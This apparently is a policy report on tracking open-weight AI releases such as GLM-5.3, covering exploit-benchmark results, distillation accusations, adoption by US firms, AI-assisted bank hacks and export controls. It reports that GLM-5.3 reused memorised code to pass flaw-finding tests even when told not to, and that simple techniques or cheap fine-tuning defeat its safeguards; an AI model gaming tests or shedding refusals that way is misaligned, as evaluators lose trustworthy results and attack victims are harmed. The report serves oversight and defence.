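CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. On 2 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that the ability to build advanced attacks had spread only to a limited extent among open-weight models. That conclusion was already out of date, because it rested on GLM-5.2 and Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights about five weeks earlier. The institute published its own test of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes the test in detail.

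The institute then ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, where each task is worth up to 16 points. GLM-5.3 first averaged 0.61, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. Staff found in the logs that it had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that control how the test software handles a model's reasoning, then ran both models again. This time GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37. GLM-5.3 reached the top level on eight tasks, seven of them with full code execution, while GLM-5.2 reached it on none. The first run had made the most dangerous open-weight model so far look worse than its predecessor.

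Opus 4.8 scored 5.22 points, also below GLM-5.3. The institute kept Opus 4.8's earlier score instead of rerunning the model with the new settings, which may have made GLM-5.3 look better by comparison. But CAISI's higher score for Opus 4.8, 38.1 percent, equals only 6.1 points.

The Japanese result is close to Z.ai's own figure of about 8.7. CAISI's is higher, at about 9.8, because CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task. These results make it unlikely that Z.ai exaggerated much. They don't show that GLM-5.3 could take over a real computer through its browser, since the test leaves out the browser's other protections. The flaws were also public, so the model may have seen analyses of them in training.

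Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, used broader tasks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once and refused none. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

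Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80 percent of the successful runs that the researchers examined, the model had used code it remembered from training. It repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when they told it not to. Remembering the original code can help a model spot what the testers changed, but not an undiscovered flaw that was always there, so the test probably overstates its ability to find new flaws. Z.ai's own model page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), describes limiting the websites a model could reach during a test to prevent cheating, but this doesn't stop a model from using remembered code. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so this behaviour alone doesn't explain the gap between the two groups.

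Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tested GLM-5.3's safeguards as well as its skills. The simple techniques that usually got past those safeguards did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Some of that difference comes from GLM-5.3's open weights, since Anthropic can run filters around its own service. Even so, the finding suggests that misusing GLM-5.3 took little skill from the day it was released. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the model's skills can also help defenders.

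| Tester | What it measured | Result for GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | ExploitBench | About 8.7 of 16 |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, best of three attempts | About 9.8 of 16 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | ExploitBench, one attempt | 8.34 of 16 |
| Irregular | 13 multi-stage attack scenarios | Completed 3 at least once |
| Anthropic | Attack-building and safeguards | Strong skills; safeguards failed 64–100% of the time |
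| Epoch AI | Index of many cyber tests | Level with closed models from 6–7 months earlier |

### Near Mythos Preview, yet six to seven months behind

Abdullahi's (2026) headline was *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, while Barry's headline for Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind on cyber. The two are much closer than they seem, although only the first suggests that a model has caught up.

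Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about 143 days later, so GLM-5.3 would have been 4.7 months behind even if the two models had been equal. That leaves a disagreement of about two months.

The choice of tasks could easily explain those two months, because Epoch AI's index averages over many cyber skills and post-training can improve one skill much faster than the rest. Irregular's results also fit a longer lag on broader work, because Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2, which came out eight months before GLM-5.3.

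When progress comes in jumps, an open model can also be "near" the best closed model in score but months behind it in time. Suppose the best closed model scores 40 on a test in February, a new one scores 60 in April, and an open model scores 55 in August. The open model is only 5 points below the April model, but it is six months behind because the last closed model it has passed is February's.

Defenders should use the lag estimate for the skill that worries them. Those who added Epoch AI's six to seven months to the date of Mythos Preview would have expected an open-weight model with a comparable ability to build attacks between early October and early November. GLM-5.3 arrived 40 to 71 days before that. The United States still had a lead, since Mythos 5 was 24 points ahead at exploiting flaws by Z.ai's own figures. The release mainly reduced the time that defenders everywhere had to prepare.

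This change would not have shown up in a general score. On 18 August, Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.3 a score of 60 on its Intelligence Index, the same as Kimi K3, according to SemiAnalysis. But Kimi K3 had achieved full code execution on none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while GLM-5.3 later achieved it on seven in the Japanese test. The testers used different set-ups, so the exact counts aren't comparable, but the difference is large, and the Japanese institute allowed only one attempt per task.

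Even an average that covers only cyber can mislead. Epoch AI estimated the open-weight lag at four months on its general index and longer on its cyber index. An official who compared the two might have concluded that cyber was less urgent, while the most dangerous cyber skill was spreading.

### What makes a release important

The three cases suggest five tests for whether a release is important enough to need a warning.

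To judge a release's ability in a security field, the agency should look for a kind of result that no downloadable model has produced before, because a few extra points may mean little. Kimi K3's completed network attack qualifies, and so does GLM-5.3's full code execution. GLM-5.2 improved on earlier scores but produced no comparable new result. A release without such a result can still matter commercially, or because it is much cheaper, but it doesn't usually call for an urgent warning. The agency should list any field it hasn't tested as unknown. For example, CAISI's biology results for GLM-5.2 don't settle whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

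The agency should measure the preparation time lost separately for each dangerous ability and compare it with the time defenders need. GLM-5.3 left defenders less than five months to prepare for attack-building.

Defenders sometimes have far less time. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. A long head start helps little against a flaw if its fix is published after the model is released, so defenders have to deliver updates faster. Devices that rarely get updates are even more vulnerable, and a specialist quoted by SecureWorld expected cheap open-weight tools to hit security cameras and building controls hardest.

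Cost per success is more informative than price per word. GLM-5.3 used more text than the other models in the Japanese test to reach the lowest scoring level, but doing so cost an average of $3.70, compared with $7.26 for Opus 4.8. All 41 tasks cost about $679, or $97 for each of the seven cases of full code execution. Lee's attacks cost roughly $1,000 each. Few organised criminal groups would find either figure a serious obstacle, although attacks on real targets would probably cost more than those on test targets.

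**Ease of running.** GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 each have about 700 billion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 700 gigabytes and fit on one server with eight H200 chips. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits because Z.ai appears to serve it that way. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs three such servers. Z.ai has also published GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters and would fit on three chips. An agency should test a smaller version separately, since it may be less capable than the larger model but many more people can run it. The need for hardware doesn't stop every criminal. The Japanese institute mentions reports of attackers running open-weight models on cloud accounts they had broken into.

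**Safeguards** deserve the least weight, because a skilled user can remove them from any open-weight model. They still affect how soon unskilled people can misuse the model. If simple prompts are enough to bypass them, the agency should assume that misuse can begin on the day of release.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ability | Higher scores only | Completed a small network once in ten attempts | Full code execution on 7 of 41 tasks |
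| Preparation time | About 4 months after Opus 4.6 | Not estimated for this ability | Less than 5 months after Mythos Preview |
| Cost | About half that of US rivals | Not measured | About $17 per ExploitBench task |
| Ease of running | One server | Probably several servers | One server; smaller version available |
| Safeguards | Refused openly malicious requests, but not attack-building | Did not stop attack tasks | Simple techniques usually worked |

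By these tests, GLM-5.3 justified an urgent warning to defenders in every country, including China. Kimi K3 justified a narrower warning to organisations with small and poorly defended networks. GLM-5.2 is the hardest to judge. It introduced no new kind of attack, but if Saxe is right about the value of private access, the model's low cost could have made it more useful to criminals than its scores suggest. A notice to security teams would have been reasonable, but not an urgent warning.

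The Japanese institute proposes that security teams use such results when deciding which flaws to fix first. Teams already consider how severe each flaw is and whether anyone is exploiting it. They would also consider whether an open-weight model has exploited it in tests, then check whether they run the affected software and whether outsiders can reach it. The institute has not yet tested whether this leads to better decisions, and it warns teams not to postpone a fix just because a model failed to exploit the flaw.

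## Tracing what a model was built from and who uses it

CAISI's tests measured how well GLM-5.3 could attack software, but did not show how Z.ai had improved the model so much in two months or who went on to use it. A monitoring agency has to investigate both, because it needs to know what narrowed the gap to choose a remedy that could work, and who is using the model to know whom to warn. If Z.ai relied on its own research, for instance, stricter account checks at American companies would barely slow it down.

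### Four ways to catch up

A developer can catch up through its own research or through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs so that it gains some of that model's abilities. It may also obtain chips that American export rules deny it, or start from weights that someone else has published.

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
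| Own research | Published methods that other labs can reproduce | Faster research at home and earlier preparation by defenders |
| Distillation from closed US models | Query logs, linked accounts, unusual mistakes that both models make | Stricter access controls and penalties |
| Restricted chips | Shipping records, purchase contracts, data-centre leases | Better enforcement of export controls |
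| Reuse of open weights | Nearly identical weights or the same internal design | Little after release, so officials would have to act before it |

Some Chinese labs have done original research. In written testimony to the House China committee, Kyle Chan pointed to Moonshot's work on attention, the step in which a language model relates each piece of a text to the others. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work of ordinary attention but only doubles that of linear attention. Moonshot combined the two in a design that can handle up to a million tokens with far less computing and memory. It could not have got this design by distilling Claude, because Claude's answers don't reveal its internal design. Chinese labs also learn from each other. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues in *Two Loops* (USCC, 2026) that open publication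 lets them work close to the frontier despite their shortage of computing power.

Evidence about chips is harder for outsiders to get. In 2025 the House China committee accused DeepSeek of using American chips that require a licence to sell to China, and said it had apparently used stolen American technology too. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think-tank memo, argues that policy should address the link between chips and stolen technology. A company that has collected answers from a rival's model still needs chips to train on them.

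Reuse of weights is easy to prove when both models are public, since an adapted model's weights usually stay numerically close to the original's. It is harder when the new model is closed. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the base. Until then, an analyst comparing American and Chinese models would have counted Composer 2 entirely as American progress.

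### The distillation accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That month, OpenAI told the House China committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. In June, Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

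The White House made the same accusation on 23 April. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation in a memo described in AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill that, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, would require assessments of such campaigns, create a public list of those responsible and authorize sanctions against them.

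In September, three US agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and they called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data that DeepSeek allegedly took.

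The agencies describe companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. Other requests went through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide customers' locations. When an American company blocked one route, software switched to another. The Chinese companies also tried to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning, which is usually more useful for training than the answer alone.

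Parts of the advisory are hard to interpret. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. DeepSeek kept updating both models, so the agencies may mean later versions. Only the older models on the list, such as GPT-4o, could have contributed to the original R1, which alarmed Washington. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can run without an account. The agencies also note that MiniMax used Claude Code to write its own software, which is ordinary use of a programming tool, not distillation.

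### Replies from China and from other American companies

The Chinese embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the accusations as a new round of technology controls driven by American unease about China's progress, especially its open models. DeepSeek's researchers have denied that R1 learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accept that the web pages used in training would have included some AI-written text.

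Several large American companies also object to how Washington frames the problem. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. Caixin Global reports that they asked policymakers not to confuse a normal development technique with unauthorized data collection, and to address the latter through targeted legal and commercial measures. In August, Meta released the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer and said it had used distillation throughout training. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, while Anthropic and OpenAI lose customers to those models.

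The signatories do not deny that Chinese companies broke the terms of use, and the account records make it likely that some did. But such records are better evidence that someone in China collected outputs in bulk than of what they did with them. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* cites research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found resellers openly offering access to Claude on Taobao, GitHub and Telegram. Ordinary Chinese developers and hobbyists also look for cheap access like this, so reseller traffic alone does not show that an AI lab is involved.

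Better evidence may become available. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful. If a distinctive alteration later showed up in a published Chinese model, anyone could confirm it by downloading the weights. So far the public has mostly had to trust companies and agencies that keep their logs private. A civil trial could expose the logs to scrutiny, but a Chinese intellectual-property specialist told Caixin that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

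### How much distillation adds

Nobody seems to have published an independent estimate of how far distillation has advanced Chinese models, in months or points. The three agencies write that it significantly shortens development and cuts costs. CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers lock in gains each time they distil a new generation of American models. These claims give the direction of the effect, but a monitor also needs to know its size.

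DeepSeek's report on R1 illustrates what distillation can do. The researchers tried two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba. The model scored 47 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition when trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, and 72.6 percent when trained instead on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. Anthropic's 16 million exchanges are 20 times as many examples, so the alleged campaigns were large enough to matter.

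But the result probably overstates how much a leading lab gains. DeepSeek could copy R1's complete reasoning, whereas American companies usually hide or shorten their models' reasoning. A small model can also learn more from a much stronger one than a near-frontier model can.

Even a perfect experiment could not assign distillation a single contribution to a model's performance, because the contribution depends on whether the developer also does original research. Suppose a model would score 50 with neither research nor distillation, 60 with either one alone, and 80 with both. Distillation then adds 10 points if the developer does no research and 20 if it does. A government that wants to block distillation should care about the 20 points the model would lose, minus whatever the developer could recover by other means, such as buying data. The House report on Chinese models cites a Forbes article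 that puts American data-labelling firms' sales of training data to Chinese labs at about $500 million a year.

GLM-5.3 shows how difficult attribution is in practice. Z.ai credits its own post-training for the model's improvement, while the agencies allege that the company had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Both can be true, since a developer would normally use distilled data in post-training, but the model's weights don't show how much of the improvement came from that data.

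In his memo, Kratsios argues that companies that build on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, Chinese models should fall further behind once American companies cut off access. To test this, an agency would need to know which accounts each company blocked and when, and then compare the models trained before and after. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were both strong models released after the February disclosures, but their strength doesn't refute his claim, because the agencies allege that the distillation continued.

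### Counting users

The most common measure of use is downloads. In a December 2025 report, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. But it also found that, a month after release, the model had been downloaded from Hugging Face only 10 percent as often as DeepSeek R1 at the same age, and less than 5 percent as often as gpt-oss. Its size was probably one reason, because few people can run a model with a trillion parameters, while the smaller version of gpt-oss runs on a good laptop.

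Three other measures are common. OpenRouter reports traffic on its platform, and Chinese open models received nearly 30 percent of its queries in some recent weeks, up from almost none in late 2024, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Hugging Face lists models derived from others, and the USCC counted more than 100,000 built on Alibaba's Qwen. Companies also sometimes disclose which models they use. The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025) reports that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company favoured Qwen over ChatGPT for its customer-service chatbot because Qwen was "fast and cheap".

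| Measure | What it misses | What can inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | How heavily each copy is used, and copies passed on elsewhere | Automated systems that fetch the same files repeatedly |
| Marketplace traffic | Models that companies run on their own or rented machines | Customers who use marketplaces mainly to find cheap models |
| Derivatives | Adapted models that stay private or don't credit the original | Experiments that nobody uses |
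| Company disclosures | Companies that prefer not to say | Statements about trials or minor uses |

If a company downloads a model once, adapts it, renames it and sells it to a million customers, the download count goes up by one, and marketplace traffic and the list of derivatives don't change. Nobody outside the company knows which model it used unless someone there talks or an outsider recognizes it. Composer 2 was close to such a case.

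Figures can also change as people repeat them. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that an American start-up pitching with an open-weight model had about an 80 percent chance of using a Chinese one. Some later accounts applied the 80 percent to all American start-ups. If a quarter of start-ups used open-weight models, about 20 percent of all start-ups would be using Chinese ones.

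### What the House inquiry found

Investigators who can demand documents learn more than they would by counting downloads. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere about their use of Chinese models, and in July they added DoorDash. The committees obtained internal documents, written answers and briefings from all three companies. The House Homeland Security Committee also lists classified briefings, consultations with AI developers, and closed-door meetings with agencies, industry and academics.

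The resulting report, published on 20 November, is by the two committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) announced it under a title that makes their view clear. Part of the evidence is in a classified annex that the public can't check. The report's facts about the companies are more reliable than its conclusions about Beijing's intentions, because they come largely from the companies themselves, which had little reason to exaggerate.

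Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so an agency that tracked payments to China would have missed this use.

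Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an account on an AI news site, sets out the chairmen's five findings:

- American businesses use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading repository over the preceding year.
- Companies choose the models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance. The best American open-weight model ranked tenth on the list the committees consulted, behind six Chinese ones.
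- Much of China's apparent progress comes from distilling American models.
- Beijing uses open release, state support and low prices to make other countries dependent on Chinese models.
- The risks are growing. For an estimated $4,400, the share of harmful requests that GLM-5.3 refuses can fall from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

The first finding is well supported but limited in scope. The chairmen call their three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", and all three were already partly public. Chesky had praised Qwen in 2025, an outsider had identified Composer 2's base model, and Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) notes that the committees' letter cited a social media post by a DoorDash founder. The inquiry therefore shows how deeply three known users rely on Chinese models, but not how many unknown users there are. The ranking in the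 second finding may already be out of date, because Amazon released Ergo eleven days after the report.

The third and fourth findings are more contentious. The third relies heavily on the September advisory, so it does not independently confirm what the agencies alleged. For the fourth, the chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This is good evidence that some people in China see dependence as a goal, but weaker evidence about the companies' aims, since they also have ordinary commercial reasons to publish weights.

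Chinese industry experts quoted by Global Times, a state newspaper, called the DoorDash request politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The warning is plausible because the companies gave price as one of their main reasons for choosing these models.

The chairmen made twelve recommendations, including support for American open-weight models and an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product and where they came from. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argued that companies will always ignore security problems to save money. If he is right, few suppliers would publish such a list unless customers or the law required it.

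### The South Korean bank breaches

The South Korean bank breaches that came to light on 30 September are among the best-documented cases of attackers using Chinese models. They exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). About 25,000 of them were customers of Shinhan Bank.

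The American security company CrowdStrike found servers the attacker had used and published its analysis on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (CrowdStrike, 2026). The attacker had left directories containing configuration files and records of AI sessions open to the internet. The main tool was ARTEX, a Chinese program that uses AI agents to probe networks for weaknesses. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's finding that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The attacker also ran sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, using GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, a model from the American company xAI.

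CrowdStrike thinks the suspect in the South Korean bank hacks may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong province (AsiaOne, *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks*, 2026). South Korean police were still examining whether an individual or a group was responsible (Lee, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, 2026). South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said AI now lets people without specialized skills hack easily.

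The case is weaker evidence about downloadable weights than it first appears. CrowdStrike found that the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. If so, a provider was running the model and could in principle have noticed the activity and closed the account. The attacker also had an American model and an American programming tool, so it is unclear how much harder the attack would have been without the Chinese models. The breaches show what a person can do with a capable model and the right software, and most of that would still be possible if DeepSeek had never published its weights.

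In a second campaign, a group that CrowdStrike links to China and calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model, according to *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (CrowdStrike, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports more than 200 targets worldwide and extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. In the 11 days from 17 October, a single ARTEX controller attacked organisations in at least 14 countries. No government had publicly confirmed CrowdStrike's attribution by early November.

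Investigators could identify the models in both campaigns because the attackers had left their servers exposed. A careful attacker who runs a downloaded model on private machines leaves no records with a provider and perhaps none that anyone else will find. Known cases probably over-represent careless attackers and hosted models, so an agency should not use the number of known cases to measure how often criminals use open weights.

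### Capability and dependence

A widely used foreign model can let people do dangerous things they could not do before. It can also make companies or governments rely on a supplier that could raise prices, change the terms or withhold new versions. The House chairmen discuss these two different harms under the same warning.

Airbnb's use of Qwen makes customer support cheaper, but it doesn't raise the highest level of capability in the United States, where stronger models were already available. Any harm it causes is dependence, which grows with the number of users and the difficulty of replacing the model. The bank breaches are a case of dangerous capability. They may have involved a single attacker, and they would have been just as damaging if no company had adopted DeepSeek's models.

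Companies are also less dependent on open weights than the chairmen's comparison with Huawei suggests. Airbnb's copies will keep working even if Alibaba changes its terms, although Airbnb might lose access to later versions. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Replacing a model doesn't require physical work on cell towers. But as the chairmen point out, adapted and renamed models are harder to find than radio equipment, and a company has to know it is using a model before it can replace it.

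Chinese military use needs a separate assessment. The committees found a July tender for a People's Liberation Army cyber training facility that required DeepSeek, and a second military project that would run models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. These records show the Chinese military finds the models useful. They are poor evidence that publishing the weights strengthened the military, which could presumably have obtained them from Chinese companies anyway.

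Another concern is that hidden behaviour can pass from a model to its derivatives. The chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking repeated about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Later training may or may not weaken such tendencies, so a buyer would need to test the finished product as well as know its origin.

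An agency should report capability and dependence separately. For capability, it needs test results, records of real attacks and an estimate of how much skill and money an attacker needs. For dependence, it should ask major users which systems contain the model and how long it would take to replace, as the committees asked DoorDash. An AI bill of materials would help companies answer the first question, but it would not reveal attackers or suppliers who conceal what they use.

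## What monitoring can do for export policy

Once a developer has published a model's weights, American export officials can do little about the model itself. They can still decide who may buy advanced chips, which foreign companies American firms may supply and, more controversially, who may use a closed American model. Tests of a new release can inform all of these decisions by giving officials a reason to add a restriction or to drop one that no longer limits anyone's access.

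### Why published weights fall outside the rules

Export controls are federal regulations on what may cross the border, including goods, services and information (Cremean, 2026, Berkeley Technology Law Journal). The main statute for products with both civilian and military uses is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through regulations that specify which products, countries and customers require a licence.

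These regulations do not cover published software or technology, so someone in Seattle can send the files of Kimi K3.1 Pro or Amazon's Ergo to a colleague in Brazil without a licence. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 legal essay in the Harvard Law Review, links this exception to First Amendment values of free access to information.

The exception is part of the regulations, so BIS could try to narrow it, as it did in 2020 for computer files that let a machine make a gun. Those files remain controlled even when posted online. Doing the same for model weights would probably lead to a lawsuit. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections either way. Even if the rule survived in court, it would mainly bind American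 publishers, because BIS has little practical power over a company that uploads files from Beijing.

Export controls also cannot keep Chinese models out of the United States, because those weights are imports. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, some administration officials suggested in the summer of 2026 that they would use export controls and other restrictions against Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation. The officials would need a different power to restrict what Americans download, possibly a 2019 executive order on technology from foreign adversaries, which Harvard Law Review describes as designed for imports.

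### What officials can still control

Chips are the easiest target for export controls because they are physical objects from a few manufacturers, so officials can follow at least some shipments, though smuggling remains a problem. BIS first restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them in October 2022, to keep certain foreign militaries and intelligence services from building advanced AI.

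A new open-weight model can change what a buyer can do with a small shipment of chips. Since November 2026, twenty-four H200 chips have been enough to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, though they were never enough to train a frontier model. A licensing officer considering such a sale therefore needs to know what the best downloadable models can do and the smallest set of chips that can run each one.

BIS can also restrict exports to a named company through the Entity List. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has been on it since January 2025, so American suppliers need a licence to send it items that the regulations cover. The listing did not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, or Americans from downloading them. Z.ai might have built better models with easier access to American chips, though, so this doesn't prove the listing failed. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said in July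 2026 that the Trump administration was almost certain to list more Chinese technology companies.

Services to such companies are harder to restrict. A company that can't buy chips may be able to rent time on them in someone else's data centre. BIS wrote in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act, still pending in Congress that June, would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. BIS has narrower powers over services that support weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence, and in May 2025 it warned that training an AI model for such a customer may require a licence.

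Export controls can, in principle, cover the weights of closed models. If an American company installs its model in a foreign data centre, it has to send the weights there, and BIS can require a licence for that. In 2026, a serious legal dispute arose over whether BIS can also stop a foreigner from typing a question into a model that stays in the United States.

### When a foreign model defeats a control

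Foreign availability is the idea that an export control does little if buyers can get a comparable product from another country. To meet the test in the American regulations, the foreign product must be of comparable quality, buyers must in fact be able to get it, and there must be enough of it to make the American control ineffective.

For a closed American model and a new open-weight model from abroad, an agency could apply the test in four steps:

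1. Identify the ability that justified the control, such as building cyberattacks.
2. Test both models on that ability, with the open model's safeguards removed.
3. Find out whether the buyers whom the control is meant to stop have the chips and staff to run the open model.
4. Compare what the control still withholds with what it costs American companies and their legitimate customers.

Suppose the American model scores 80 at building attacks, and the best alternative available to a restricted buyer scores 50. The export control keeps a 30-point advantage from that buyer. If a Chinese company then publishes a model that scores 78, the advantage shrinks to 2 points. The control still costs American sellers at least as much as before, and probably more, because their former customers can now use the Chinese model instead. If the new model scores only 60, the control still withholds a 20-point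 advantage and may be worth keeping.

How much an export control still withholds can depend on which ability it targets. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding known flaws but 24 points behind at exploiting them. From late August 2026, a control meant to keep foreigners from finding flaws with AI would have withheld almost nothing, while one meant to keep them from exploiting flaws would still have withheld a good deal. An official with only a general ranking of models could not have seen this difference.

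The third step matters because a buyer can easily copy a model's files but not the computers needed to run them. If chip controls leave a buyer with no machines that can run a trillion-parameter model, a control on closed models may keep some of its value after a comparable open model is released. It could lose that value a month later if a smaller version of the open model comes out that the buyer's machines can run.

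Restricting a closed model may still be useful when a comparable open model is available abroad. The government might want to stop rivals from distilling the closed model, and they could learn something from its answers even if they had the open one, though they would learn less the more similar the two models were. A finding that foreign availability has made a control ineffective also applies only to models at or below the open model's level. That level will remain available permanently, but the next closed model may be well above it.

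### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The Biden administration wrote a version of this reasoning into a rule a week before it left office. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, required a licence to send advanced chips or the weights of the most advanced closed models to customers in any country, but made exceptions for close partners. BIS argued that a rival could steal or divert the chips or weights even from an ally.

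The export control on model weights started at 10^26 training operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary for exporters, notes that the control exempted open-weight models even above that threshold. The exemption was consistent with NTIA's advice six months earlier not to restrict open weights for the time being. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that the exemption left most open-source AI development outside the controls. That is true, but BIS could hardly have included published weights without changing its general exception for published technology.

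The rule also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. According to ArentFox Schiff's legal alert *The Parting Blow*, this let the threshold rise with open releases. For example, if a company had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, other companies would not have needed a licence to export closed models trained with fewer operations.

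Someone who trained an open-weight model further and kept the result private could also come under the control. The National Law Review text of the same alert gives the limit as 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations, or a quarter of the operations used to train the best open-weight model, whichever was higher. In the example, the limit would be 7.5 × 10^25. Companies unsure whether the control covered their model could rely on technical opinions from the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, which would have given the institute a formal part in export decisions.

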